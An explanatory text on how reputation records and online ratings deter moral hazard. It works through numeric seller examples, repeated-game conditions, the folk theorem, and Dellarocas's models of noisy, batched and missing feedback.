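# Reputation as a deterrent to moral hazard: when a visible record of past behaviour makes people work hard and report honestly

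## What is moral hazard, and how could a visible record reduce it?

Moral hazard is the temptation to act badly when the action is hidden from the person it affects. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* gives the example of an Airbnb host, who may skimp on cleaning between stays because the next guest won't know until they arrive. Guests who expect a dirty flat book elsewhere or stay at home, so the temptation also costs hosts money, including those who would have cleaned.

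A common remedy is a record, meaning any information about someone's past behaviour that future partners can see. Village gossip and the star ratings on a shopping site are both examples. Dellarocas (2003) points out in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* that most ancient and medieval communities relied on word of mouth to keep trade going before states had the means to enforce contracts. Since the early 1980s, economists and game theorists (who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what other people choose) have asked when such a record is enough to make people work hard and report honestly. Since the late 1990s, online marketplaces have given them many sales on which to test the answers.

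### The seller and the adviser

The standard case is a seller whom the buyer pays in advance. The seller decides how carefully to check and pack the item only after the buyer has paid, when nobody is watching.

The same problem can affect an adviser's honesty as well as a worker's effort. Suppose a client asks which of two pension funds to buy. The adviser knows which is better but earns a commission on only one of them, and the client cannot check the answer. Game theorists call such a recommendation cheap talk, meaning a message that is free to send and that nobody can prove at the time. If the two will never deal again, the adviser recommends the fund that pays the commission, whichever fund is better. A client who knows about the commission therefore learns nothing from the advice.

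Buyers of goods can inspect what they receive, but advice is harder to judge because a fund may fall after good advice and rise after bad. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, note that with experts it can be hard to tell whether an outcome is good or bad news, even after the event. Some advice, such as stock picks, is easier to score. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), in *Reputation Systems*, describe an early ratings website, iExchange.com, that displayed reputations for stock market analysts based on how their picks had performed.

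### A single sale

Suppose a good is worth 20 to the buyer if the seller takes care and 0 if not. The buyer pays a fixed price of 10 in advance. Care costs the seller 8.

| What happens | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller takes care | 10 − 8 = 2 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Buyer pays, seller skimps | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Buyer does not pay | 0 | 0 |

Once the buyer has paid the 10, the seller keeps 2 by taking care and the whole 10 by skimping, so a seller who thinks only of money skimps. The buyer can foresee this and would lose 10 by paying, so the buyer does not pay and no trade takes place. Both would have preferred the careful sale, which creates a total gain of 12 (the 20 that the buyer receives less the 8 that care costs).

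No trade is also the only equilibrium outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A buyer gains nothing by paying a seller who would skimp, and a seller who won't be paid gains nothing by planning to take care. It is not an equilibrium for the buyer to pay and the seller to take care, because the seller would gain 8 by skimping while the buyer still pays.

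Promises to take care do not help either, since nothing makes the seller keep them. If payment comes afterwards, the buyer is tempted to cheat instead. Tadelis describes how, before eBay bought the payment service PayPal, buyers on the auction site paid by cheque or money order and could cheat by not sending the payment. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis observe that a contract would remove the moral hazard if it could specify a consultant's effort, with pay for adequate work and none for shirking. But a court cannot easily establish how hard a consultant thought, and a lawsuit over a parcel would cost far more than the parcel.

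The result depends little on the particular numbers. Tadelis uses a good worth $25, a price of $15 and a shipping cost of $5. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, uses a product worth 1 that takes effort costing less than 1. In both versions, care is worth more than it costs and the buyer pays first, so a purely selfish seller facing a single sale keeps the money and makes no effort.

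### Bad behaviour and bad sellers

Moral hazard is about what people do, but buyers also worry about what kind of person they are dealing with. Adverse selection arises when buyers or clients cannot tell good sellers or advisers from bad ones beforehand, so the bad ones stay in the market. For example, a host may know that a flat has a defect and say nothing about it. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis illustrate the difference with a company that wants to hire consultants. The company faces adverse selection if it cannot judge how skilled they are, and moral hazard if it can vet their skill but cannot watch them work. Often it can neither vet their skill nor watch them work.

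Adverse selection can make a market collapse even when nobody makes a bad decision after the sale. Suppose that, of 100 sellers of the same good, 30 always take care and 70 never do. Game theorists call an agent who behaves in one fixed way whatever the incentives a commitment type. A buyer who picks a seller at random gets a good worth 6 on average (a 30% chance of getting 20) and will not pay 10 for it. At a price of 6 or less, the careful sellers, who spend 8 on every sale, lose money and leave, and buyers then face only the careless ones. The economist George Akerlof made this kind of collapse famous in a 1970 article on the market for "lemons". Resnick and colleagues illustrate it with old LP records, whose owners know about scratches that a buyer on the internet cannot see.

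### Deterrence and selection

A visible record can help with either problem. It can deter sellers from skimping if they know that future buyers will see complaints and go elsewhere. It can also help buyers identify good sellers, so that bad ones lose sales or leave, even if no seller behaves differently.

Average quality can rise by the same amount whether careless sellers improve (deterrence) or leave (selection). Suppose 100 sellers each make one sale a month, and 60 of them take care, so 60 per cent of buyers are content. The site then begins to publish ratings. If 20 careless sellers start taking care, the figure rises to 80 per cent. It also rises to 80 per cent if 25 careless sellers leave and nobody else changes, because 60 of the remaining 75 are careful. To tell deterrence from selection, a researcher has to track individual sellers and how much each one sells, since a bad seller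 who shrinks to a tenth of the old volume lifts the average nearly as much as one who leaves. Even then, researchers disagree, as they do about why buyers became more satisfied after eBay changed its rating rules in 2008. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) attributes the gain mainly to better behaviour, while *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) attributes 49 to 77 per cent of the improvement to selection.

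The distinction matters in practice. In a town with one plumber, customers have no one else to choose, so ratings help only if the plumber worries about getting bad ones. Ratings no longer deter a seller who is about to retire, because a bad one would do them no harm, but old ratings still help buyers judge what sort of seller they are dealing with.

Reputation here means what others expect of an agent, given the record. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes reputations as links between past behaviour and expectations of future behaviour. In its example, most people distrust a stranger who offers them a cheap watch on a subway platform, but are readier to believe the same offer from an established jeweller. The customer may believe the jeweller because the jeweller is honest, or because the jeweller is as greedy as anyone but has a shop to lose. Cabral uses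 "reputation" for believing someone "to be something" and "trust" for expecting someone "to do something", though he admits that economists commonly call both reputation.

In practice the two reasons overlap. If customers are trying to work out who is honest, a greedy jeweller gains by acting as an honest one would, so the customers' efforts at selection also deter cheating. Deterrence can in turn help with selection, because a cheat may leave the trade once cheating is no longer profitable.

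### The shadow of the future

Deterrence depends on present conduct having consequences later. Resnick and colleagues call this "the shadow of the future", a phrase they borrow from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, author of *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). When two people deal with each other over a long time, they learn about each other's abilities and character, and the prospect of a returned favour or injury gives both a reason to behave. Strangers who meet once have neither the history nor the prospect. A rating system partly restores both, because a buyer who will never come back leaves a rating that the next buyer reads. This matters a great deal on eBay, where most trade is between strangers. Dellarocas cites eBay data in which 89 per cent of buyer–seller pairs traded only once in five months.

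For this to work, according to Resnick and colleagues, participants must stay around long enough to expect future dealings, someone must collect feedback and make it visible, and people must use it when they decide whom to trust. Skimping won't hurt the later sales of the seller of the good worth 20 if that seller can come back under a new name, if the cheated buyer never files a complaint, or if later buyers pay their 10 without looking at the ratings.

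Game theorists study situations like this as repeated games, in which people play the same game period after period. A long-run player stays in the game for many periods, while a short-run player takes part once and cares only about that period. Typically, one long-run seller faces a series of short-run buyers, as the firm does with its customers in *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007). A short-run buyer who is cheated has no future business to withhold, so later buyers have to punish the seller. Punishment of a cheat by people other than the victim is called community enforcement.

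How well later buyers can punish a careless seller depends on what they can see. Under perfect monitoring, they see the action itself, so everyone learns whether the seller took care. Under imperfect monitoring, they see only a noisy sign of it. In Mailath's example, a diner tastes the meal without seeing the cook at work, and high effort makes a good meal more likely but does not guarantee it. Likewise, the postal service may crush a parcel that the seller packed well. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) presents a mathematical model of a marketplace like eBay, in which the buyer has some probability of a bad result even when the seller tries, and a higher probability when the seller does not.

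A record's effect also depends on how much the seller cares about future profits. The discount factor, written δ (the Greek letter delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. With a δ of 0.9, a profit of 2 on next month's careful sale is worth 1.8 today, and the same profit a month later is worth 1.62. Impatience is one reason for a δ below 1. In the model of binary feedback, δ can also be the chance that the game continues, so a seller with one chance in ten of closing down each month has a δ of 0.9 without being impatient. Skimping saves that seller 8 today but puts at risk a profit of 2 in every later month, so whether a record deters skimping depends on how many more months the seller expects to stay in business and how much weight those months get.

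## When is the threat of lost business enough to make a seller take care?

Once we know how buyers will treat a seller who cheats, we can calculate whether the seller of the good worth 20 gains by skimping.

The simplest case rests on three assumptions. Everyone knows that the seller cares only about money. The record never shows skimping by a careful seller, though real records sometimes do. And once skimping shows up in the record, no buyer ever pays this seller again. Game theorists call this last rule a grim trigger, because a single visible offence sets off a permanent punishment.

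### The condition

Let p be the price, c the cost of care, and q the probability that skimping shows in the record before the next sale. The seller makes one sale a month.

A seller who always takes care earns p − c every month, so with discounting the whole stream is worth

V = (p − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (p − c)/(1 − δ).

With a price of 10, a cost of 8 and a δ of 0.9, V is 2/0.1, or 20.

Now let the seller skimp once and then go back to taking care. Skimping saves c today. With probability q it shows, and the seller loses all later business, which is worth δV today. On average, then, skimping costs the seller δqV. Taking care pays if δqV is at least c. Putting in the value of V and rearranging gives

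p − c ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δq).

The left-hand side is the seller's margin on a careful sale. The same condition applies to a seller who plans to skimp every month until the record shows it, so a long spell of cheating is no more tempting than a single lapse.

If cheating always shows (q = 1), the margin must be at least 8 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.89, to deter it, so the price must be at least 8.89. If cheating shows only a quarter of the time, the price must be at least 11.56. At a price of 10, the later business is worth 18 today, so the risk of losing it outweighs the 8 saved by cheating only if cheating shows at least 8/18 of the time, or 44 per cent.

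The table gives the lowest price at which care pays, for a seller whose cost of care is 8.

| Discount factor (δ) | Cheating always shows | Shows half the time | Shows a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.08 | 8.16 | 8.32 |
| 0.9 | 8.89 | 9.78 | 11.56 |
| 0.8 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 16.00 |
| 0.5 | 16.00 | 24.00 | 40.00 |

Economists have derived the same condition in several ways. Cabral takes the simplest case, where the price is 1 and cheating is always detected, and finds that trust can hold if δ is greater than the cost of effort. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, gives an equivalent formula, with an interest rate in place of δ and the chance that quality goes unnoticed in place of q.

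A patient seller needs only a small profit margin to stay honest. At a δ of 0.99, a price of 8.32 can be enough even if the record misses three cheats out of four. At a δ of 0.5, with a record that misses half of them, the price would have to be 24. The good is worth only 20 to the buyer, so no price the buyer would accept can keep the seller honest.

How often the seller trades matters because δ is the weight the seller gives the next sale, and a sale three months away counts for less than one next month. If the same seller traded once a quarter instead of once a month, δ would fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, and the lowest price at which the seller takes care would rise from 8.89 to 10.97. At a price of 10 the seller would then skimp, even with the same character and the same record.

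Slow news weakens the threat of lost business as much as infrequent sales do. Shapiro's formula for delayed detection implies that a seller who trades monthly, and whose buyers take three months to learn of cheating, also needs 10.97, because the seller can skimp on three parcels before any buyer leaves.

### Why honest sellers must earn a premium

If the price only just covers the cost of care, a careful seller makes nothing on future sales and so loses nothing when buyers leave. Klein and Leffler (1981) built their theory on this point in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In their model, buyers tell one another about quality at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even so, when competition pushes the price down to the cost of good quality, every firm cheats. Buyers expect this and will pay only for the worst quality.

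A firm has something to lose only if its price is above cost. Klein and Leffler compare the difference to "protection money" that customers pay to make the firm keep its promise. They find the same idea in Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

The premium depends on how much a seller can save by cheating, which may be less than the whole cost of care. In Shapiro's model, it is proportional to the gap in cost between good quality and a minimum quality, such as one the law enforces. If a safety rule obliges every seller to spend at least 3 on each parcel, a cheat saves 5 instead of 8, and the lowest price falls from 8.89 to 8.56. A stricter minimum benefits buyers who want good quality, but those who would have been happy with something cheaper and worse can no longer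 buy it.

A cheat may also be able to sell more than an honest seller. Suppose a seller normally ships one parcel a month but could accept three orders before the first complaint appears. At a price of 10, honesty is worth 20, while taking the money for three parcels without shipping them is worth 30. A higher price makes honesty more attractive, but only slowly, because the cheat also collects it on every order. For honesty to be worth as much as cheating, the price must reach 11.43 with three orders and 20, the most any buyer would pay, with six, while no price is high enough with ten.

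Klein and Leffler derive the general version of this limit and think that most goods fall well inside it. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the premium would stop deterring cheating only if a firm that cheated could expand its output more than twentyfold. Their exception is money, which costs so little to print that an issuer who cheats can expand output enormously. They offer this as a reason governments usually supply money.

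### Won't competition remove the premium?

A margin above cost ought to attract rivals, who would cut the price until the margin disappeared. If so, the threat of lost business would fail in the markets where buyers have the most sellers to choose from.

Klein and Leffler reply that no rival can gain by undercutting, because buyers would take the lower price as a sign that the rival will skimp. Suppose a newcomer offers the parcel for 8.50. A buyer who knows the costs can work out that this seller's future business is worth only 4.50 today, less than the 8 that skimping would save, and will expect a bad parcel. Buyers therefore refuse any price below the lowest one that keeps a seller honest.

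Rivals compete instead by spending money on things that are worth little if the business fails, such as a sign with the firm's name on it, a carpet cut to fit the shop, or advertising. At a price of 8.89, the future margins are worth 8.89 at the time of the first sale, so newcomers will spend up to that amount to enter the market. Spending that much leaves them no profit overall, but they still have a reason to take care, because they recover the money only if customers come back.

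In Shapiro's model the outlay is a loss on early sales. Nobody trusts a newcomer, so a newcomer has to sell good quality at the price of the worst quality until buyers learn that it is good. In the parcel example, the newcomer spends 8 on the first parcel and receives nothing for it, then earns a margin of 0.89 a month from the second month on. Those later margins are worth exactly 8 today. Shapiro writes in the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), that the premium both discourages sellers from cutting quality and compensates them for investing in a reputation.

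The entry cost is also needed to deter cheating if cheats can come back under new names. Klein and Leffler assume they cannot, but Cabral drops this assumption and finds that trust collapses when a new name is free. His remedy is an initial outlay of at least the cost of effort divided by δ. For the parcel seller, this is 8/0.9, or 8.89, the same amount that newcomers spend in Klein and Leffler's account.

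Their reply works only if buyers know roughly what care costs. Klein and Leffler accept that most buyers don't, and argue that this is why firms advertise conspicuously. A buyer may not be able to tell whether a high price reflects a good margin or an inefficient factory, but can see that a firm has paid a celebrity a lot of money, which it could hope to recover only from years of profitable sales. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the celebrity uses the product, and it makes sense for firms to advertise that they have advertised ("as seen on" a famous television programme).

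Their evidence for this is thin. They point out that unbranded products had 1 per cent of the American market for children's aspirin and 7 per cent of the market for regular aspirin, as one would expect if parents paid extra for assurance. But parents might equally have bought the familiar brand out of anxiety or habit, without thinking about what its maker stood to lose.

A firm that cheats can lose other investments besides its advertising. A firm that buys a specialised machine instead of renting one loses money on the resale if customers leave, so it needs a smaller premium to stay honest. Klein and Leffler give the example of a franchiser that owns the land under its franchisees' restaurants. A franchisee who has fitted out a kitchen there loses much of that investment if the franchiser ends the contract. A chain also stands to lose repeat business sooner than a single restaurant would,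 because a traveller who eats badly at one branch may avoid all the others.

### A known last sale

So far we have assumed that the seller always has another month ahead. Now suppose everyone knows the seller will retire at the end of December.

If trade ends in December, the seller has no later business to lose that month and skimps. December's buyer foresees this and does not pay. A clean record in November therefore can't win the seller any business in December, so the seller skimps in November too, and November's buyer does not pay either. The same reasoning rules out a sale in every earlier month, so no parcels are sold all year. Klein and Leffler add that a higher price cannot help, because no premium, however large, deters the seller from skimping on the last sale.

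Game theorists call this kind of reasoning backward induction. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), illustrates it with the chainstore paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978. A chain with shops in 20 towns faces a possible rival in each, one after another. A price war in the twentieth town would frighten off nobody, because no rivals remain, so the chain won't fight there. It therefore gains nothing by fighting in the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. This is a paradox because it seems obvious that the chain should start a price war with the first rival to frighten off the other 19.

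Whether a business has a last possible closing date matters much more than how long it lasts. If the parcel seller has a one in ten chance of closing each month, the business lasts ten months on average, yet care can be an equilibrium at a price of 8.89, because in any month the future looks the same as it did at the start. If the business will certainly close after a thousand months, that equilibrium unravels. Rasmusen points out that the same happens when the closing date is uncertain but the business must close by some final date. A shopkeeper whose lease runs out in five years, and who may leave sooner, faces such a date.

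Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that both anecdotes and experiments point to cooperation in games that are long but finite. The argument that cooperation unravels in such games assumes that everyone is sure the seller is selfish, sure that everyone else is sure of it too, and so on. A small chance that the seller is honest by nature can be enough to stop the unravelling.

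It can also fail when the one-off game has more than one equilibrium. Players can then agree to finish with the better one if everyone has behaved and the worse one if someone has not, so they have something to lose even at the end. This is not possible in the parcel sale, because its only one-off equilibrium outcome is no trade.

### The folk theorem

When there is no known last sale, care can be an equilibrium, but so can many other patterns of trade. If buyers paid only in even-numbered months, the δ between sales would be 0.81 and the seller would need a margin of 1.88 to stay honest. The margin of 2 at a price of 10 is enough, so this custom is also an equilibrium. A buyer who paid in an odd month would get a bad parcel, because nobody would hold it against the seller, so no buyer pays in odd months.

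The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If a game has no known end and the players are patient enough, any set of average payoffs can result from some equilibrium, provided that the players could reach those payoffs by some combination of actions and that each player gets more than the worst the others could force on them. The worst that buyers can do to the parcel seller is refuse to pay, which leaves the seller with 0.

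The proof works by choosing a pattern of behaviour and punishing anyone who departs from it, but people must be willing to carry out the punishment. The economist James Friedman solved this by having everyone return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-off game, so that nobody gains by abandoning the punishment. The buyers' grim trigger works this way. Once the seller's record is ruined, the seller has no reason to take care, so each buyer does best by staying away.

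Harsher punishments may hurt the people who impose them. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem still holds for patient players if those who fail to punish a cheat are punished too. With three or more players, the result also requires a technical condition that allows each punisher to be rewarded separately.

Most buyers on a large marketplace will not return to collect any such reward. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied how the folk theorem changes when one side is replaced every period. Short-run buyers do what is best for them that day, given what the seller is likely to do, so they will neither overpay now for the sake of later trade nor punish a cheat at a loss to themselves. A version of the folk theorem still holds when equilibria are restricted in this way.

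The limit caps the parcel seller's average profit at 2 a month, although it might seem possible to earn more by taking care only some of the time. At a price of 10, a buyer breaks even if the seller takes care half the time, so a seller who openly tossed a coin before packing each parcel to decide whether to take care would earn 2 or 10 with equal chances, an average of 6.

Buyers see how the parcel turned out, but not the coin. They will pay only if the seller is at least as likely to take care as to skimp, so the seller must be willing to take care. On a day of care the seller earns 2, and the days that follow can average no more than M, the best average the seller can ever achieve. So M is at most (1 − δ) × 2 + δM, which means M is at most 2. Fudenberg and colleagues prove the same kind of cap for any game with a single long-run player, and the cap remains as the player becomes more patient.

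They also show that it matters who moves first. In their example, a long-run player meets a series of one-time partners, and each side would gain by cheating the other. If the partner moves first, both can cooperate, because the long-run player can respond to cheating immediately and has future dealings to protect. If the partner moves second or at the same time, the partner cheats, so the long-run player does too. The parcel trade depends on buyers paying in advance because a record of the seller's conduct would not restrain a one-time buyer who paid after delivery.

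The seller's average profit can thus be anything from 0 to 2 if the seller is patient enough. A profit of 0 is always possible, because the no-trade equilibrium of a single sale is still an equilibrium when repeated every month, whatever the price, the discount factor or the quality of the record. The condition on p, c, δ and q therefore makes care possible but does not guarantee it. If the condition fails, even a permanent boycott, the worst punishment buyers can impose, is too weak to make the seller take care.

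Rasmusen concludes that it is "meaningless" to claim that a particular kind of behaviour arises in an equilibrium of such a game. Fudenberg and colleagues do not say which equilibrium is right, but they suggest that, with a single long-run player, the one that player likes best is a natural candidate. In Cabral's example, advertising determines the equilibrium. Buyers trust a new seller only if the seller has spent enough on advertising, but they do so only because they all expect this.

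The same gap affects how buyers read a good record. Whatever has happened before, the seller and the next buyer face the same game they faced at the beginning. Mailath and Samuelson observe that the theory gives customers no reason to think a firm is more likely to make an effort now because it has often done so in the past. In the theory, a seller with ten years of perfect parcels could lose every customer tomorrow just because each expected the others to leave.

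## What happens when the record is noisy?

The condition for care assumed that the record never shows a careful seller as having skimped. Now suppose that one in ten carefully packed parcels arrives broken, that every badly packed parcel arrives broken, and that buyers can see only the condition in which a parcel arrives.

Under a grim trigger, a seller who always takes care now loses all future business after ten sales on average. The threat also deters less, because a business that bad luck will soon end is worth less. At a price of 10 and a δ of 0.9, the business was worth 20 with a reliable record but is now worth 10.53, which is the margin of 2 divided by 1 − 0.9 × 0.9. Skimping saves the seller 8 but raises the chance of losing the business from 10 to 100 per cent, which costs 8.53 on average, so the seller still takes care. If more than one in nine parcels sent with care arrived broken,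 the seller would skimp.

Buyers can punish broken parcels for a shorter time, but they can't excuse them altogether, because the seller could then skimp every time and blame the post. For a more patient seller, with a δ of 0.99, a nine-month boycott after each broken parcel is long enough to deter skimping, but eight months is too short. With nine-month boycotts, the business is worth 108, compared with 18 under a permanent boycott and 200 with a reliable record.

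Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same pattern in cartels. The firms in their model agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms raise their output for a fixed time, then cut it again.

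In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. Price wars follow only from weak demand. The firms still fight them, because if low prices went unpunished, each firm would gain by overproducing when prices were normal. Once a war has started, no firm gains by cutting its output alone. Green and Porter thought that their model fitted American rail freight in the 1880s well. With figures close to the estimates for that industry, a price war would start about once a year and last ten weeks.

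The nine-month boycott works like the custom of trading only in even-numbered months. Buyers stay away even though they know the seller packed the broken parcel properly, as the seller always does in this equilibrium. They lose nothing by staying away, because anyone who paid during the boycott would get a bad parcel.

### A site that counts complaints

How heavy must the penalty be on a site like eBay, and what does it cost honest sellers? The model of binary feedback by Dellarocas gives an exact answer. He circulated it in 2003 and published a later version in 2005 as *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*. In each period, one long-run seller meets a new group of buyers:

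1. The seller puts one item up for auction and promises good quality.
2. The site shows x, the number of negative ratings among the seller's last N.
3. Buyers bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule each buyer does best to bid what they expect the item to be worth to them.
4. The seller, who now has the money, takes care at a cost of c or skimps at no cost. The item turns out bad with probability α (alpha) after care and with a higher probability β (beta) after skimping.
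5. The buyer, who sees the item but not the seller's effort, leaves a positive or a negative rating.

A bad item is worth nothing, and a good one is worth w to the second-highest bidder, whose bid sets the price. If buyers think the seller will take care with probability s, the price is [(1 − β) + s(β − α)]w. Dellarocas assumes that buyers rate truthfully, arguing that someone who will never meet the seller again gains nothing by lying.

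The N ratings on record are only roughly the latest N, because each new rating replaces a stored one at random. A seller therefore can't time a lapse for when an old negative rating drops out.

The model has many equilibria, including one in which the seller never takes care. Dellarocas looks for the one that pays the seller most, which for a patient seller is also the best for buyers. In it, a seller with no negatives always takes care, and the chance of care falls by the same amount with each negative:

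s(x) = 1 − x × (1 − δ + δ/N) / [δ(β − α)² × w/c].

Short-run buyers bid what they expect the item to be worth, so a bad rating can lower the price only if the seller really has become more likely to skimp. Punishing a bad rating therefore requires the seller to take less care afterwards.

In Dellarocas's main example, δ is 0.999, α is 0.1, β is 1, N is 30, and a good item is worth 1.5 times the cost of care. If care costs 8, as before, the item is worth 12. Each negative rating then cuts the chance that the seller takes care by about 2.8 percentage points and the price by 0.31.

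| Negatives in the last 30 | Chance of care | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.80 |
| 5 | 86% | 9.27 |
| 10 | 72% | 7.75 |
| 20 | 43% | 4.70 |
| 30 | 15% | 1.64 |

A fall of 0.31 can offset the 8 saved by skimping because a negative stays in the window for 30 sales on average, which costs the seller about 8.89 in later income, valued today. Skimping raises the chance of a negative by 90 percentage points, so the expected loss is 90 per cent of 8.89, or 8. The seller therefore gains exactly as much from care as from skimping, whatever the number of negatives. This is also the weakest part of the explanation, since an indifferent seller has no reason to take care with exactly the probabilities that buyers expect.

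### When the penalty runs out

The chance of care can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much a bad record can cost. The seller's strategy works only if a window full of negatives still leaves some chance of care, which requires

w/c > [δ + N(1 − δ)] / [δ(β − α)²].

In the example the right-hand side is 1.27, so an item worth 1.5 times the cost of care meets the condition. If w/c is below β/(β − α)², which is 1.23 here, no equilibrium gives the seller a higher payoff than skimping every time.

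The gap between β and α is squared because noise has two effects. It makes care less valuable to the buyer, since a careful seller's item may still turn out bad and a careless seller's may turn out well. It also makes ratings a poorer guide to what the seller did. If only 60 per cent of skimped items turned out bad, instead of all of them, a good item would have to be worth more than four times the cost of care.

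### What noise costs an honest seller

A negative has to cost the seller at least 8.89, or skimping would pay. But a careful seller also gets a negative on one sale in ten, and so loses an average of 0.89 a sale through bad luck. In general, the loss is αc/(β − α) a period.

If the seller could make a binding promise to take care, buyers would always pay 10.80 and the seller would earn 2.80 a sale. Economists call this the first-best outcome. Noise reduces the seller's profit by 0.89, or about a third, to 1.91. The loss is the same whatever the item is worth, so it is a smaller share of profit where margins are high. For an item worth 20, the first-best profit is 10 and the loss is 9 per cent of it.

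The losses come mostly from periods after bad luck, when the seller takes less care and buyers pay less. Over the long run, the seller in the example averages between 12 and 13 negatives out of 30 and takes care on 64 per cent of sales.

### Why the latest rating is enough

A site that shows only a seller's latest rating can serve buyers as well as one that shows the last 30, because the loss formula does not contain N, the number of ratings shown. With only one rating shown, a negative cuts the next price from 10.80 to 1.90, and the chance of care at the next sale falls to 18 per cent. The seller loses 8.90 at the next sale instead of 0.31 at each of many sales, but the two losses have the same present value.

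Publishing the full history does not help either. The proof is similar to the one that capped the parcel seller's average profit at 2. Let V be the most that the seller's business can be worth in any equilibrium. The business is worth at most V after a positive rating, and it must be worth at least 8.90 less after a negative one, or the seller would skimp. A careful seller gets a negative rating one time in ten, so the seller still loses an average of 0.89 a sale, however many old ratings buyers can read. Dellarocas proves this with a method from *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994), by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine.

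A long window can be worse than a short one for a seller who trades rarely. When δ is 0.999, the threshold for w/c hardly changes with N, rising from 1.24 for a window of one to 1.27 for a window of 30. When δ is 0.9, it rises from 1.37 to 5.35 over the same range, because the seller gives little weight to a slightly lower price twenty sales from now. A short window also works better when sellers can escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

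The result depends on buyers already knowing what kind of seller they face. In the model, everyone knows what care costs the seller and how often things go wrong despite it, so buyers learn nothing from old ratings. Dellarocas thinks this is reasonable for online shops, where the main question is whether the seller ships the item, but less so for professional services, where ability varies. For example, someone choosing a plumber with one recent complaint would want to know how many good reviews came before it.

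But a long record can backfire even when buyers are unsure about the seller. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studied a seller who may be a commitment type that always takes care. Each buyer sees how many times the seller skimped in the last K sales, but not when. In the model, care costs the seller less when the buyer trusts them. If K is small enough, buyers get close to the best possible result in every equilibrium.

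If K, the number of past sales each buyer can see, is large, there are also equilibria in which the seller skimps once in every K sales. When K is 30, a buyer who sees one lapse knows that the seller is not honest by nature, but puts the chance of a lapse this time at only about one in 30 and buys anyway, so the seller loses no sales by skimping. A longer memory lets more buyers see each lapse but gives each of them less reason to refuse to buy. Buyers in this model see the seller's actions exactly, though Pei shows that the results still hold with a small amount of noise.

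Dellarocas's result also depends on having only two outcomes, good and bad. He leaves open what happens when an item can be slightly late, slightly damaged or missing, and when sellers can choose among several levels of effort.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people do use older ratings. In a survey of the field, Dellarocas describes a 2002 experiment by Claudia Keser in which strangers played a trust game repeatedly. Players did slightly better when they could see all of a partner's past ratings than when they could see only the latest one, contrary to the prediction that they would do equally well either way.

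### Publishing ratings in batches

The loss of 0.89 a sale is the smallest possible only if the site publishes each rating as it arrives. In *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, Dellarocas (2006) found that a site can reduce the loss by holding ratings back and publishing a summary after every few sales, if careful sellers earn a high enough margin.

Suppose the site publishes ratings in pairs, buyers punish the seller only if both parcels arrived broken, and the seller doesn't learn the first rating before the second sale. Both parcels break in 1 pair in 100 if the seller is careful, and in 1 pair in 10 if the seller skimps on one of them. To outweigh the 8 saved by skimping, the punishment must be about 89, ten times as heavy as before. But a careful seller is punished for only 1 pair in 100, so the average loss from noise is 0.89 a pair instead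 of 0.89 a sale, or half as much.

The margin matters because such a heavy penalty is possible only if the seller has enough future profit to lose. Updating records in batches also gives a dishonest seller longer to cheat before anyone finds out. *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, from the R. H. Smith School of Business, describes this as the trade-off that determines how often a site should update its records.

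### Wrong ratings

Some buyers press the wrong button, and others complain no matter what they receive. Dellarocas treats both as extra noise. A buyer sees a bad outcome with probability α if the seller is careful and β if the seller is careless. If a share ε (epsilon) of buyers report the opposite of what they saw, a careful seller gets a negative rating with probability ε(1 − α) + (1 − ε)α, and a careless one with probability ε(1 − β) + (1 − ε)β.

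Suppose one buyer in twenty leaves the wrong rating. In the example, the careful seller's chance of a negative rises from 10 to 14 per cent and the careless seller's falls from 100 to 95 per cent. Each negative must then cost the seller more, and honest sellers get more of them, so the loss from noise rises from 0.89 to 1.38 a sale, about half of the first-best profit of 2.80. If one buyer in ten leaves the wrong rating, w/c must be at least 1.59, so the item worth 1.5 times the cost of care is no longer valuable enough for the strategy to work.

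### Missing ratings

Many buyers leave no rating, so a site has to decide how to treat missing ratings. It can count them as positive, count them as negative, or ignore those sales. Dellarocas finds that counting them as positive works best.

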